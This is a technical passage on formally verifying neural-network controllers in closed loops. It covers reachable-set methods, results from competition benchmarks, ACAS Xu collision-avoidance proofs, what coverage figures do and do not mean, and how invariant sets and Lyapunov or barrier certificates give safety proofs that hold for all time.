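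They also don't eliminate wrapping. In some of the experiments, the true reachable sets shrank towards a single point while both versions' computed sets exploded. Xie and Alanwar traced the explosion to the boxes that carry the remainders from step to step. It began once a box was about one unit wide.

### Splitting the set

A tool can split the initial set as it splits a network's inputs, and carry each piece around the loop separately. In the small loop, a cut at zero again makes the linear bounds exact. The state also never changes sign, so two runs of ten updates give the true answer.

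Splitting is inefficient with interval bounds because the width of every piece, however small, still grows by half at each update. Proving that |x| stays within 1 for ten updates takes 58 equal pieces, and proving it for eleven takes 87. A plant with six state variables that needed 58 pieces in each direction would need about 38 billion in total.

Splitting therefore works best together with bounds that already keep the dependence. Everett and colleagues used linear bounds that were looser than an earlier method's but much faster to compute, then used part of the saved time for splitting. They reported a fivefold reduction in excess size with 150 times less computation. In a test of DiffReach on a graphics processor, splitting into eight pieces cut the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gains were smaller for a robot arm with ten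 joints, where 512 pieces narrowed the computed range of the hand's position along one axis from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampled trajectories covered 0.48.

### CLIPPER: refining plant and network together

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, can also split the set partway through the horizon. It treats the whole horizon as one network of alternating controller and plant layers. To do this, it encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds, as CROWN does with activation functions. Branch and bound can then split a neuron or a state variable at any update, depending on which split is expected to bring the greatest improvement.

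By default, CLIPPER computes a box at each update and starts the next update from that box. If a box overlaps the unsafe set or misses a required goal, CLIPPER can recompute it using linear bounds that run back through several updates. These bounds keep the relationships between coordinates and between times that the boxes discard.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the closed-loop competition, after converting them to discrete time. The specification is true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved six of those. It also computed reachable sets for the four problems with false specifications, so it completed ten analyses, compared with eight for CORA and four for CROWN-Reach. The developers had to modify CROWN-Reach because it has no discrete-time mode.

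| Problem | State variables | Updates | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
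| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading turns the reachable set. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, so wrapping affects it on these problems and it has to split more often. Training also affects how long a proof takes. The two navigation rows have the same plant and initial set, but both tools finished much sooner with the network that its developers had trained to be robust.

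On these problems CLIPPER always split state variables and never a neuron. In the unicycle's 500-neuron network, only seven neurons were undecided in the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant's equations. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting at later updates as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set.

The balance changes when the controller works from images. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency-braking system for which earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 regions undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but a simple calculation of braking distance, with no analysis of the network, was enough to settle 1,105 of those.

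### Working backwards from the unsafe set

*Backward reachability* starts from the unsafe set and computes which earlier states lead there. If none of them is in the initial set, the loop is safe. In the small loop without disturbance, each update halves x, so only states with |x| above 2 can fail at the next update, and only states with |x| above 1,024 can fail at the tenth. The interval from −1 to 1 contains none of these states.

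This was easy because the loop has a simple formula, x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). A tool has only the network, which it can't run in reverse. If ReLU(−x) is 0, then x could be any non-negative number. Everett and colleagues point out that the weight matrices are often not invertible either. The problem is also circular, because the tool needs the command to find the earlier state, and the command depends on that state. Bak and Tran's backward search avoided this by rounding the network's inputs. The command was constant within each rounded cell, so only the aircraft's motion had to be reversed.

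With a disturbance of |w| up to 0.1, a state in the small loop *may* fail at the next update if |x| is above 1.8, and it *must* fail if |x| is above 2.2. Between these values, the outcome depends on the disturbance. A safety proof has to rule out every state that may fail, so it can use a set that is too large. The set has to be too small when proving that the system reaches a goal, because it can include only states that must get there.

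*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) stated that no scalable algorithm existed for computing such sets directly. Two months later, the same lead researchers presented a way to approximate them in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. FABRIC searches the whole operating domain for states whose next state could lie in the target and draws a box around them, without inverting the network. It then repeats the search inside this box, where the bounds on plant and network are tighter. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, repeating the search reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

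When the target is a goal, FABRIC looks for a smaller box inside the first one and accepts it only if a forward analysis shows that every state in it lands in the target. Each backward step therefore includes a forward analysis and takes more computation than a forward step. For this reason, the developers ran at least three quarters of the horizon forwards and the rest backwards, then checked the two results against each other where they met.

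On the unicycle, FABRIC was 4 to 8 times faster than the same group's earlier forward method at proving either safety or arrival at the goal. But the forward method can prove both in one run, while FABRIC needs two, so FABRIC was only 2.2 to 3.7 times faster at proving both. On TORA, where the forward method takes two or three seconds, FABRIC was slower. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster at proving safety but took up to twice as long to prove both.

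Forward analysis has also become faster since then. In CLIPPER's tests, the same earlier method took 3,941 seconds for the unicycle, about 50 times as long as CLIPPER. It is an open question whether backward steps would still save time when combined with CLIPPER.

### How the cost grows

The number of terms needed to describe a set and the number of pieces produced by splitting it both grow quickly with the number of state variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 35 terms in three variables, 2,380 in thirteen and about 1.35 million in seventy-three, where one of the variables is time. Halving a set along each of n state variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, and doing it twice produces 4ⁿ. In Wang and colleagues' tests, POLAR-Express took 9 seconds on a problem with six state variables and 529 seconds on the quadrotor with twelve. The two networks were the same size, but the plants also differed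 in complexity.

A tool can avoid the explosion of terms by giving up precision. DiffReach stores only linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of variables. Shen and Chou applied it to six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. The analysis took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one quadrotor, and the computed ranges of position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of sampled trajectories. The sets were looser for the robot arm, which has only 40 variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is.

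Wider initial sets are harder to analyze because more neurons are undecided and the plant's equations curve more across the set. In spacecraft docking, for example, POLAR-Express solved a version in which the two position coordinates started between 24 and 26 and the velocity was fixed. No tool in CLIPPER's tests solved a version in which the positions started between 70 and 106 and the velocities also varied. The second version had fewer updates, 40 instead of 120, but a larger network.

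Each update in the horizon adds at least one round of computation, and more if the tool keeps links across many updates. The FABRIC paper divides the unicycle's 47 forward updates into segments of ten or fewer to keep each problem manageable. Compounding error is the greater difficulty. When Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor analysis to five times the usual horizon, 42% of the runs ended with sets of infinite size. Splitting the three angles that describe the quadrotor's orientation reduced this to 24%.

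A long horizon is practical when the computed set shrinks at every update, as it does in the small loop with linear bounds, because extra updates then only add computing time. With interval bounds, the set's radius would reach 4 × 10¹⁷ after 100 updates, or ten seconds of operation, even though the vehicle never leaves its lane.

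## What a completed analysis establishes

If the computed sets stay small enough up to the horizon, the analysis proves a definite claim about the modelled loop. Its value depends on the claim's exact wording, especially which starting states, disturbances and times it covers.

### Claims and their quantifiers

Write X₀ for the initial set, W for the allowed disturbances, T for the horizon and x(t) for the state at time t. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is". A proof that the loop avoids the unsafe set U establishes

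∀x(0) ∈ X₀, ∀w ∈ W, ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∉ U

Other common claims begin with the same two quantifiers, over starting states and disturbances, but differ in what follows them. The examples below come from the 2026 ARCH-COMP, the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on.

| Claim | What follows "∀x(0) ∈ X₀, ∀w ∈ W" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid U | ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∉ U | A rotating body keeps out of a box of states for 3 s |
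| Reach a goal G | ∃t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∈ G | The TORA cart enters a target region within 5 s |
| Reach G while avoiding U | x(T) ∈ G, and ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∉ U | A robot misses an obstacle and is in its goal region at 6 s |
| Stay within limits L during a period | ∀t ∈ [a, b]: x(t) ∈ L | A pendulum's angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s |

Staying within limits means avoiding everything outside them, but the period checked can start late to give the controller time to settle. To prove that the system reaches the goal set G, a tool shows that its computed set lies entirely inside G. An over-approximation is sound here too, because if the larger set fits inside G, so does the true one.

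In the reach claim, ∃t comes after ∀x(0), so each starting state can have its own arrival time. Suppose a vehicle moves at 1 metre per second towards a gate 1 metre long, starting anywhere up to 10 metres in front of it. Every run passes through the gate within 11 seconds, but the reachable set is always 10 metres long and never fits inside the gate. A tool that checks for a single moment when the whole set is in the goal will therefore fail to prove the claim unless it splits the starting states into short intervals.

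In the small loop, requiring a claim to hold for every allowed disturbance can make it false. Starting from x = 0.5 with no disturbance, the state is within 0.2 of the centre after two updates. If w is 0.1 at every update, the state after k updates is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5ᵏ, which is always above 0.2. The claim "reach |x| ≤ 0.2" is therefore false for |w| ≤ 0.1, but the state always reaches |x| ≤ 0.25 within three updates.

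### When a quantifier goes missing

One competition problem involves a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Most advisories leave the pilot a choice of accelerations, and the claim is that the aircraft stay apart for ten updates whatever the pilot chooses. Some tools can't handle all the choices efficiently, so the organisers also allow analyses that assume a fixed strategy, in which the pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

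With the pilot's aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved safety for the middle strategy. CORA and CROWN-Reach then found a near collision for the other strategy. So the safety claim for all pilots is false at that descent rate, even though three results for that rate are marked "verified". At 19.5 feet per second both strategies are safe, but this doesn't prove the original claim, because a pilot who mixes accelerations could receive different advice later on.

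Disturbances can leave a similar gap. The unicycle problem includes an unknown error in the acceleration, which JuliaReach treated as constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the run. A varying error can push a vehicle much further off course than a constant one. For example, if the factor 0.5 in the small loop were 1.5, each update would turn x into −0.5x + w. A constant push of 0.1 would settle the vehicle 0.067 from the centre, but a push of the same size that changed sign at every update could keep it swinging 0.2 to either side.

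The fourth tool, immrax, instead changes how the controller connects to the plant. It models the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the other three model each command as constant until the next update. On the single pendulum, those three proved the claim, and immrax found a run that violates it. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed-loop systems.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

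A tool reports "verified" if it has proved the claim for the whole initial set and "falsified" if it has found a run that violates the claim. Otherwise it reports "unknown".

A claim about all starting states is false even if it fails for very few of them. In the airplane problem, three velocities and three angles each start anywhere between 0 and 1. JuliaReach simulated the airplane from the corner where all six equal 1, and the airplane left its permitted range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. This refutes the claim but doesn't show whether an airplane that starts near the middle of the set would also leave the range.

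An "unknown" result usually reflects the tool's precision rather than the system's safety. On one version of the double pendulum, CORA stopped without a proof after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the same initial set into 225 pieces and proved the pendulum safe in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach did so in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. The result also depends on the tool's settings. CORA was inconclusive on the quadrotor and on attitude control in the discrete-time tests that accompanied CLIPPER, but it proved the continuous-time versions of both in the competition, where its developers tuned it for each problem.

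An unsafe loop can also end up as "unknown" if the search for a failing run finds none. An engineer who needs a definite answer has to try tighter bounds, more splitting or a better search for failures.

### The 2026 competition

Four tools attempted twelve problems on the same 64-core server. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no controller has more than twelve inputs. The table gives the time each tool took to prove the claim. A dash means the tool's developers reported no result.

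| Problem | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA cart, ReLU network | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 65.6 s |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 1 s | unknown | 67.3 s | 824.7 s |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
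| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard network | 6 s | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 227.2 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – |

With its continuous commands, immrax was the fastest tool on cruise control, at 0.12 seconds. It also proved two TORA claims in about 0.04 seconds each and the robust navigation claim in 33 seconds. Its attitude-control result is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their table but describe it as verified in their text.

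The analyses cover short time horizons, and their claims are sometimes stricter than "no accident". In cruise control, for example, the car in front brakes suddenly and the following car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel behind it. At 30 metres per second that is 52 metres, so the car could violate the requirement without crashing.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. The initial set also leaves little margin. At the corner nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so an over-approximation less than 2% too large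 already crosses the limit. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, their tool proved the claim in 7 seconds.

A result described as "verified" may cover only a small part of the original initial set. In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole, and after eight seconds the cart's position, the pole's angle and the angle's rate of change must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 updates, each of which can add error. CORA proved the claim only after its developers reduced the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which left 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only for an initial set a hundredth as wide in six dimensions, which is a millionth of a millionth of the original volume.

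Progress on these problems has been slow lately. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, which had the same problems and a fifth tool, NNV. The four returning tools settled almost exactly the same problems in both years. The main change in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

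### Training a network to be easier to verify

In the navigation problem, two networks steer the same robot around the same obstacle. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but they were trained differently. The standard network learned from individual states. The robust one learned from a small set of states around each individual state, and its weights were adjusted according to its outputs over the whole set. This should favour networks whose commands don't change sharply between neighbouring states, and such networks are easier to bound.

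CORA proved the claim in about 412 seconds for the standard network, where it had to split the initial set repeatedly, and in 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one, and its time fell by a factor of six. JuliaReach and immrax proved the claim only for the robust network. CORA's speedup was much larger than CROWN-Reach's, a factor of about 180, perhaps partly because the tool is well suited to set-based training, which its developers helped to develop.

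Both networks satisfy the claim, so the difference in time shows that one proof was harder, not that the robot was in more danger. The competition didn't test whether robust training makes the robot slower or less precise. A controller labeled "more robust" can still break its limits, as three tools showed for the double pendulum, although its limits are tighter than those for the "less robust" controller.

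If an engineer can still change the controller, retraining it may be the easiest way to get a proof. Retraining is harder to apply when the network must reproduce an existing design, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

### ACAS Xu: a proof for 90.3% of starting states

In 2020, Clavière and colleagues tried to prove that the neural-network version of ACAS Xu prevents collisions. The full controller has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The team assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which leaves five networks. They used the starting circle, two fixed speeds and 20-second horizon given in the first section.

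The analysis divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the inward headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, giving 198,764 starting cells. One reason for dividing the initial set is that any box around the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided.

From each cell, the analysis follows boxes of aircraft states, each paired with the turn command in force. If the bounds on a network's scores leave several commands possible, the analysis continues with a separate box for each. The number of boxes could grow fivefold at every update, so the analysis merges the closest boxes that share a command until at most five remain. Merging keeps the computing time manageable but loosens the bounds on the aircraft's states. If the proof fails for a cell, the analysis splits the cell into eight pieces and retries the proof on each. It can split each piece once more.

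The computation took about 12 days on a 24-core machine. It proved that 90.3% of the starting states are safe until the intruder leaves the circle. This percentage is the *coverage*:

coverage = 100% × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64) / 198,764

Here n₀ is the number of whole cells proved safe, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pieces proved safe after one cut and two cuts. Suppose the proof fails for a whole cell but succeeds for six of its eight pieces. Each of the other two is then cut into eight smaller pieces, and the proof succeeds for ten of those sixteen. The cell contributes 6/8 + 10/64, or about 0.91 of a cell.

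Unproved states are most common where the intruder approaches from the front left or front right. Coverage is around 75% in those regions and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Those regions also took roughly fifty times as long to analyse.

### Collisions elsewhere in the operating range

In 2022, Bak and Tran tried to cover the whole operating range, with distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cells and searched backwards from them. They soon found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, as described in the first section.

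Several of these cases have recognisable causes. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately commands a turn, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs.

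They also proved the system safe under narrower conditions, with the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to a version of the system that rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees, and it checks for collisions only once a second. They confirmed the collisions they found by replaying them on the original system. The proof would apply to a real controller if a manufacturer built the same rounding into it.

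This is consistent with the 90.3% result, which concerns one pair of speeds and a shorter starting distance. That pair is a single point in a range of 1,100 by 1,200 feet per second, so the result covers zero percent of the full operating range by volume.

### Work since 2022

Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the closed-loop problem into a set of benchmarks and used random simulations to estimate how close each one is to the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the most thorough recent analysis, of the related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It covers networks with 270 neurons each, for intruders in level flight, and leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories.

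The previous advisory determines which network is in use. Teuber and colleagues proved the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, each in about 20 minutes. They found unsafe cases for the networks used after the other six advisories. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses the advisory, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, they found counterexamples even for the two networks they had proved safe.

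The method also lists every region of unsafe states within the range it covers. It found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network, taking 3.7 to 5.5 hours for each network. This list is much more useful for repairing a network than a single counterexample. The "do not climb" proof is another reason not to treat an "unknown" result as evidence of danger. Approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and only an exact check of each one showed that the network was safe.

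*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) argues that nobody can certify such a network for aircraft without exhaustively verifying it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) responds with a different claim, about whether the system matches the lookup table it replaces. The method compares the network with the table at every point of the table's grid and stores the entries the network gets wrong in a small correction table. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the entries right, and the correction table brings the combined system to 100%.

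That 100% is the share of table entries on which the system gives the intended advice. It doesn't show that the intended advice prevents collisions or cover the points between the grid lines. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified versions of the aircraft systems, and the full versions have up to 10,000 times as many states.

### Why coverage is not a probability

Coverage of 90.3% does not mean that an encounter has a 90.3% chance of being safe or a 9.7% chance of ending in a collision.

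In the small loop, suppose the initial set runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and an analysis proves safety only for starting positions between −0.45 and 0.45. The coverage is 90%, regardless of how often each starting position occurs. If the vehicle nearly always starts close to the centre, it may start in the proved region 99.99% of the time. If the controller always takes over just after a lane change, at 0.48, the vehicle never starts in that region. The vehicle is in fact safe from every unproved position, including 0.48.

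The same applies to aircraft. Clavière and colleagues' grid gives every arc and heading equal weight, but an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second meets more traffic from ahead than from behind. Measured on that grid, at least 90.3% of starting states are safe, and the true share could be as high as 100%, since they did not search the remaining cells for collisions. Turning coverage into a failure rate would require knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs and what happens in the unproved ones.

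Counting the inputs that violate a property does not give a failure rate either. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) presents a way to estimate this count. For a property about distant, slow intruders, one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has a "violation rate" of at least 2.35%, which is the share of possible inputs that violate the property, not how often the network fails in use. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score. Because the system chooses the option with the lowest score, a violation means that the network ranks flying on as the worst option, and the likely result is an unnecessary turn rather than a collision.

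### What a partial proof is good for

Engineers can use a partial proof to decide where to look for problems. Clavière and colleagues suggest generating more training data for encounters from the front left and front right, where coverage was lowest. Their map of proved cells is also roughly symmetrical between left and right, as it should be, because the problem is symmetrical too. A lopsided map would have suggested a flaw in the networks or in the analysis.

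The map can also be useful in flight. If an encounter begins in a proved cell, the proof applies to it, provided that the model's assumptions hold. If it begins outside the proved cells, the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar check for a ground vehicle. The method works backwards from the obstacles to find a set containing every state that could lead to a collision within a fixed time, such as two seconds. The vehicle then checks whether its current state is in this set. If it isn't, the vehicle is guaranteed to be safe in the model for that time. If it is, the alarm may be false, because the set is an over-approximation and can include safe states.

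Such a check needs an accurate measurement of the current state, and the aircraft's speeds must match those in the proof. It must also be repeated, because each answer holds only up to the horizon. A vehicle outside the set now may be inside it a second later, when it may be too late to act.

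## From a few seconds to all time

A proof that covers ten seconds doesn't show that the system is safe after that. Extending the proof still leaves later times uncovered, and each extra controller update adds computing time and usually some error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes how this affects a system that steers a taxiing aircraft. A controller that updates more often usually controls better, but earlier analyses could prove safety for less of its state space, because the same stretch of time contained more steps and the error accumulated at each one.

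A finite computation can sometimes prove safety for all future time. Suppose an analysis starts from a set X₀, finds no unsafe state on the way, and after some number of updates arrives at a set that fits inside X₀. The analysis has already covered every state in that set as a starting state, so the same proof applies again from there, and can be repeated indefinitely.

The small loop meets this condition at its first update. Its analysis began with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and |w| at most 0.1. One update later, x is between −0.35 and 0.35, which is inside the starting interval. The vehicle therefore stays within 0.5 of the centre forever, and the other nine updates weren't needed.

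The repetition works only if the loop follows the same rules each time. If obstacles move on a timetable, for example, they may be somewhere else when the vehicle returns to its old position, so the state has to include their positions too. The motion between updates also has to stay clear of the unsafe set.

### Invariant sets

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If g(x, w) is the state one update after x, then S is invariant when

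∀x ∈ S, ∀w ∈ W: g(x, w) ∈ S

Checking one update is enough, because the state after it can be treated as a new starting state to which the same argument applies. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) give the proof in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*. If the reachable set fits back inside X₀ only after several updates, X₀ and the sets in between together form an invariant set.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, list three conditions that together prove safety for all time:

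1. S contains the whole initial set.
2. S is invariant.
3. S contains no unsafe state.

The first and third conditions only compare sets. The second involves both the network and the plant, but only for one update, so errors can't compound. The hard part is finding S. The set of all safe states rarely works, because S has to leave out states such as a car one metre from a wall at full speed, which hasn't crashed yet but will.

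### The small loop, for ever

Let the disturbance satisfy |w| ≤ d, and try the interval from −r to r as the invariant set. The loop halves x and adds w, so the largest possible |x| after one update is 0.5r + d. The interval is invariant if 0.5r + d ≤ r, which means r ≥ 2d. No interval with r < 2d is invariant, because a constant disturbance of d drives the vehicle towards 2d.

A tool without the formula has to use its bounds on the network. In the earlier calculations, the next radius before adding the disturbance was 0.75r for linear bounds with slope 1/2 and 1.5r for intervals.

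| Method | Radius after one update | Invariant if | Smallest r for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.5r + d | r ≥ 2d | 0.2 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75r + d | r ≥ 4d | 0.4 |
| Intervals | 1.5r + d | never | none |

For d = 0.1, the exact check passes at r = 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the check with linear bounds passes at r = 0.4, since 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. At r = 0.3, the check with linear bounds gives 0.325 and fails, although that interval is invariant. Since the edge of the lane is at 1, the exact map proves safety for all time for d up to 0.5, and the linear bounds prove it for d up to 0.25.

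Interval bounds can prove invariance if the lane is split, and this takes far fewer pieces than splitting did over a fixed horizon. Three equal pieces of the lane from −1 to 1 are enough. On the piece from 1/3 to 1, the command lies between −1 and −1/3, so the next state is at most 1 − 1/6 + 0.1, or about 0.93. By symmetry, the next state from the left-hand piece is at least about −0.93, and from the middle piece |x| reaches at most 0.6. All three pieces stay inside the lane after one update, so the whole lane is invariant. Carrying separate pieces forward through ten updates with interval bounds took 58 of them, even with no disturbance. The invariance check needs only three because it compares each piece with the whole lane after one update, before the piece can widen further.

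### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

In one dimension an interval is enough, but with several state variables an invariant set can have almost any shape. Researchers often describe it with a function V that assigns a number to each state. The set then consists of all states where V is at most some limit ρ.

A *Lyapunov function* is like an energy that the loop keeps losing. For a loop that should settle at a state x*, Li and colleagues state the conditions as

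V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ > 0

V never rises along a trajectory, so if it starts below ρ, it stays below ρ. V also shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each update, so the trajectory converges to x*, which is more than safety requires. In the small loop without disturbance, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each update, so κ = 0.75. If the motion is continuous, with x′ = f(x), the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x). The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory.

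A steady wind can keep the loop from ever settling. Li and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the disturbance may add up to ψ(w) to V at each update:

V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

If ψ(w) never exceeds v, and v/κ ≤ ρ, then the set where V ≤ ρ is invariant, because an update from its edge gives a value of V of at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. For the small loop, V(x) = |x| and ψ(w) = |w| satisfy this with κ = 1/2 and v = d. The smallest ρ is then 2d, as before.

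A *barrier certificate* drops the requirement to settle anywhere, so it suits a vehicle that has to keep moving. It is a function h that is at least 0 on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, it must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0

The value of h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h approaches 0, so h never becomes negative. For a plant with x′ = −x and a lane from −1 to 1, h(x) = 1 − x² works because its rate of change is 2x², which is never negative. Other barrier certificates only bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set. A *control* barrier function requires only that at least one permitted command satisfy the inequality at each state. This proves that a safe command exists, but a separate proof must show that the network gives one.

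### Training a candidate and checking it everywhere

For simple plants, an engineer can often write V by hand. For harder ones, the usual approach is to train a second neural network to act as V, with a penalty wherever the inequality fails at a sampled state. The trained V may still violate the inequality at states that were not sampled, so a verifier uses branch and bound to check every state in a region, treating the plant, the controller and V as one function. The resulting proof does not depend on the training being reliable.

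The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN works on boxes, but the set V < ρ is rarely a box. V usually doesn't decrease everywhere in a surrounding box B, even when it is a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that each x in B satisfies V(x) ≥ ρ, or satisfies both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B. States outside the set pass automatically because they meet the first condition. In continuous time, the researchers also exclude a small region around x*, so the proof shows that trajectories enter that region and stay there, but not that they converge to x*.

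When the verifier finds a state that violates the inequality, the engineer can add this counterexample to the training data and train again. The engineer can also train directly on the verifier's bounds, which makes the result easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that a model for a drone moving in two dimensions was five times faster to verify when trained this way than when trained on counterexamples.

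Zhou and Tripakis study how to check candidates that have already been supplied. Their test problem is an object moving in a plane, with two state variables. The safe region is 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98, and the candidate is the slightly smaller rectangle 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. A general-purpose logic solver, given the network and the plant together, took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 20 minutes for one with two layers of 56. It reached the one-hour time limit on every larger network.

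They then divided the work between a network verifier, which bounds the commands over a rectangle of states, and the logic solver, which checks whether the plant stays inside the candidate under every command within those bounds. If the answer is unclear, the method splits the rectangle and tries again. This took between 0.4 and 3 seconds for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. It also worked when an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement, taking at most 5.2 seconds.

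For one of the nine networks without the unknown factor, the method proved that the rectangle is not invariant. The controller could still be safe, because the object might leave the rectangle but remain in the safe region, or a different set might be invariant.

### Proofs for a finished controller

Many methods train the controller and its certificate together, but a regulator who receives a finished controller can't do this. Song and colleagues presented a method for that case in October 2026. They train a neural network to make a reversible change of the state's coordinates, so that simulated trajectories that start in a fixed cube in the new coordinates stay there. They then use alpha-beta-CROWN to try to prove that one update maps the whole cube into itself. If the proof succeeds, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is also invariant, and it can have a very irregular shape.

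The method found and proved an invariant set for each of the 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum (two state variables), 20 for a cart-pole (four) and five for a simplified vertical-take-off aircraft (six). Song and colleagues compared it with an existing method that normally adjusts the controller while searching for an invariant set, but they kept the controller fixed. The existing method found no invariant set for any of the 45 controllers and was slower on the pendulum and cart-pole problems.

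The sets vary greatly in size compared with the preferred region that specialists had chosen for each plant. The pendulum sets had between 52% and 73% of the preferred region's volume, the cart-pole sets between 4% and 150%, and the aircraft sets about 0.02%. The aircraft sets are also thin. A typical one has a volume of 0.012, while the smallest box around it has a volume of about 4, so an aircraft that starts at an arbitrary point in that box is almost certainly outside the set, and the proof doesn't cover it.

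The method also searches for an invariant set without considering which states are unsafe, so the user must check that the set avoids them. The model includes no disturbance and describes the system only at each update. Song and colleagues suggest ignoring the motion between updates when they are frequent enough, but this is a practical judgement that is not part of the proof.

### Other ways to obtain an invariant set

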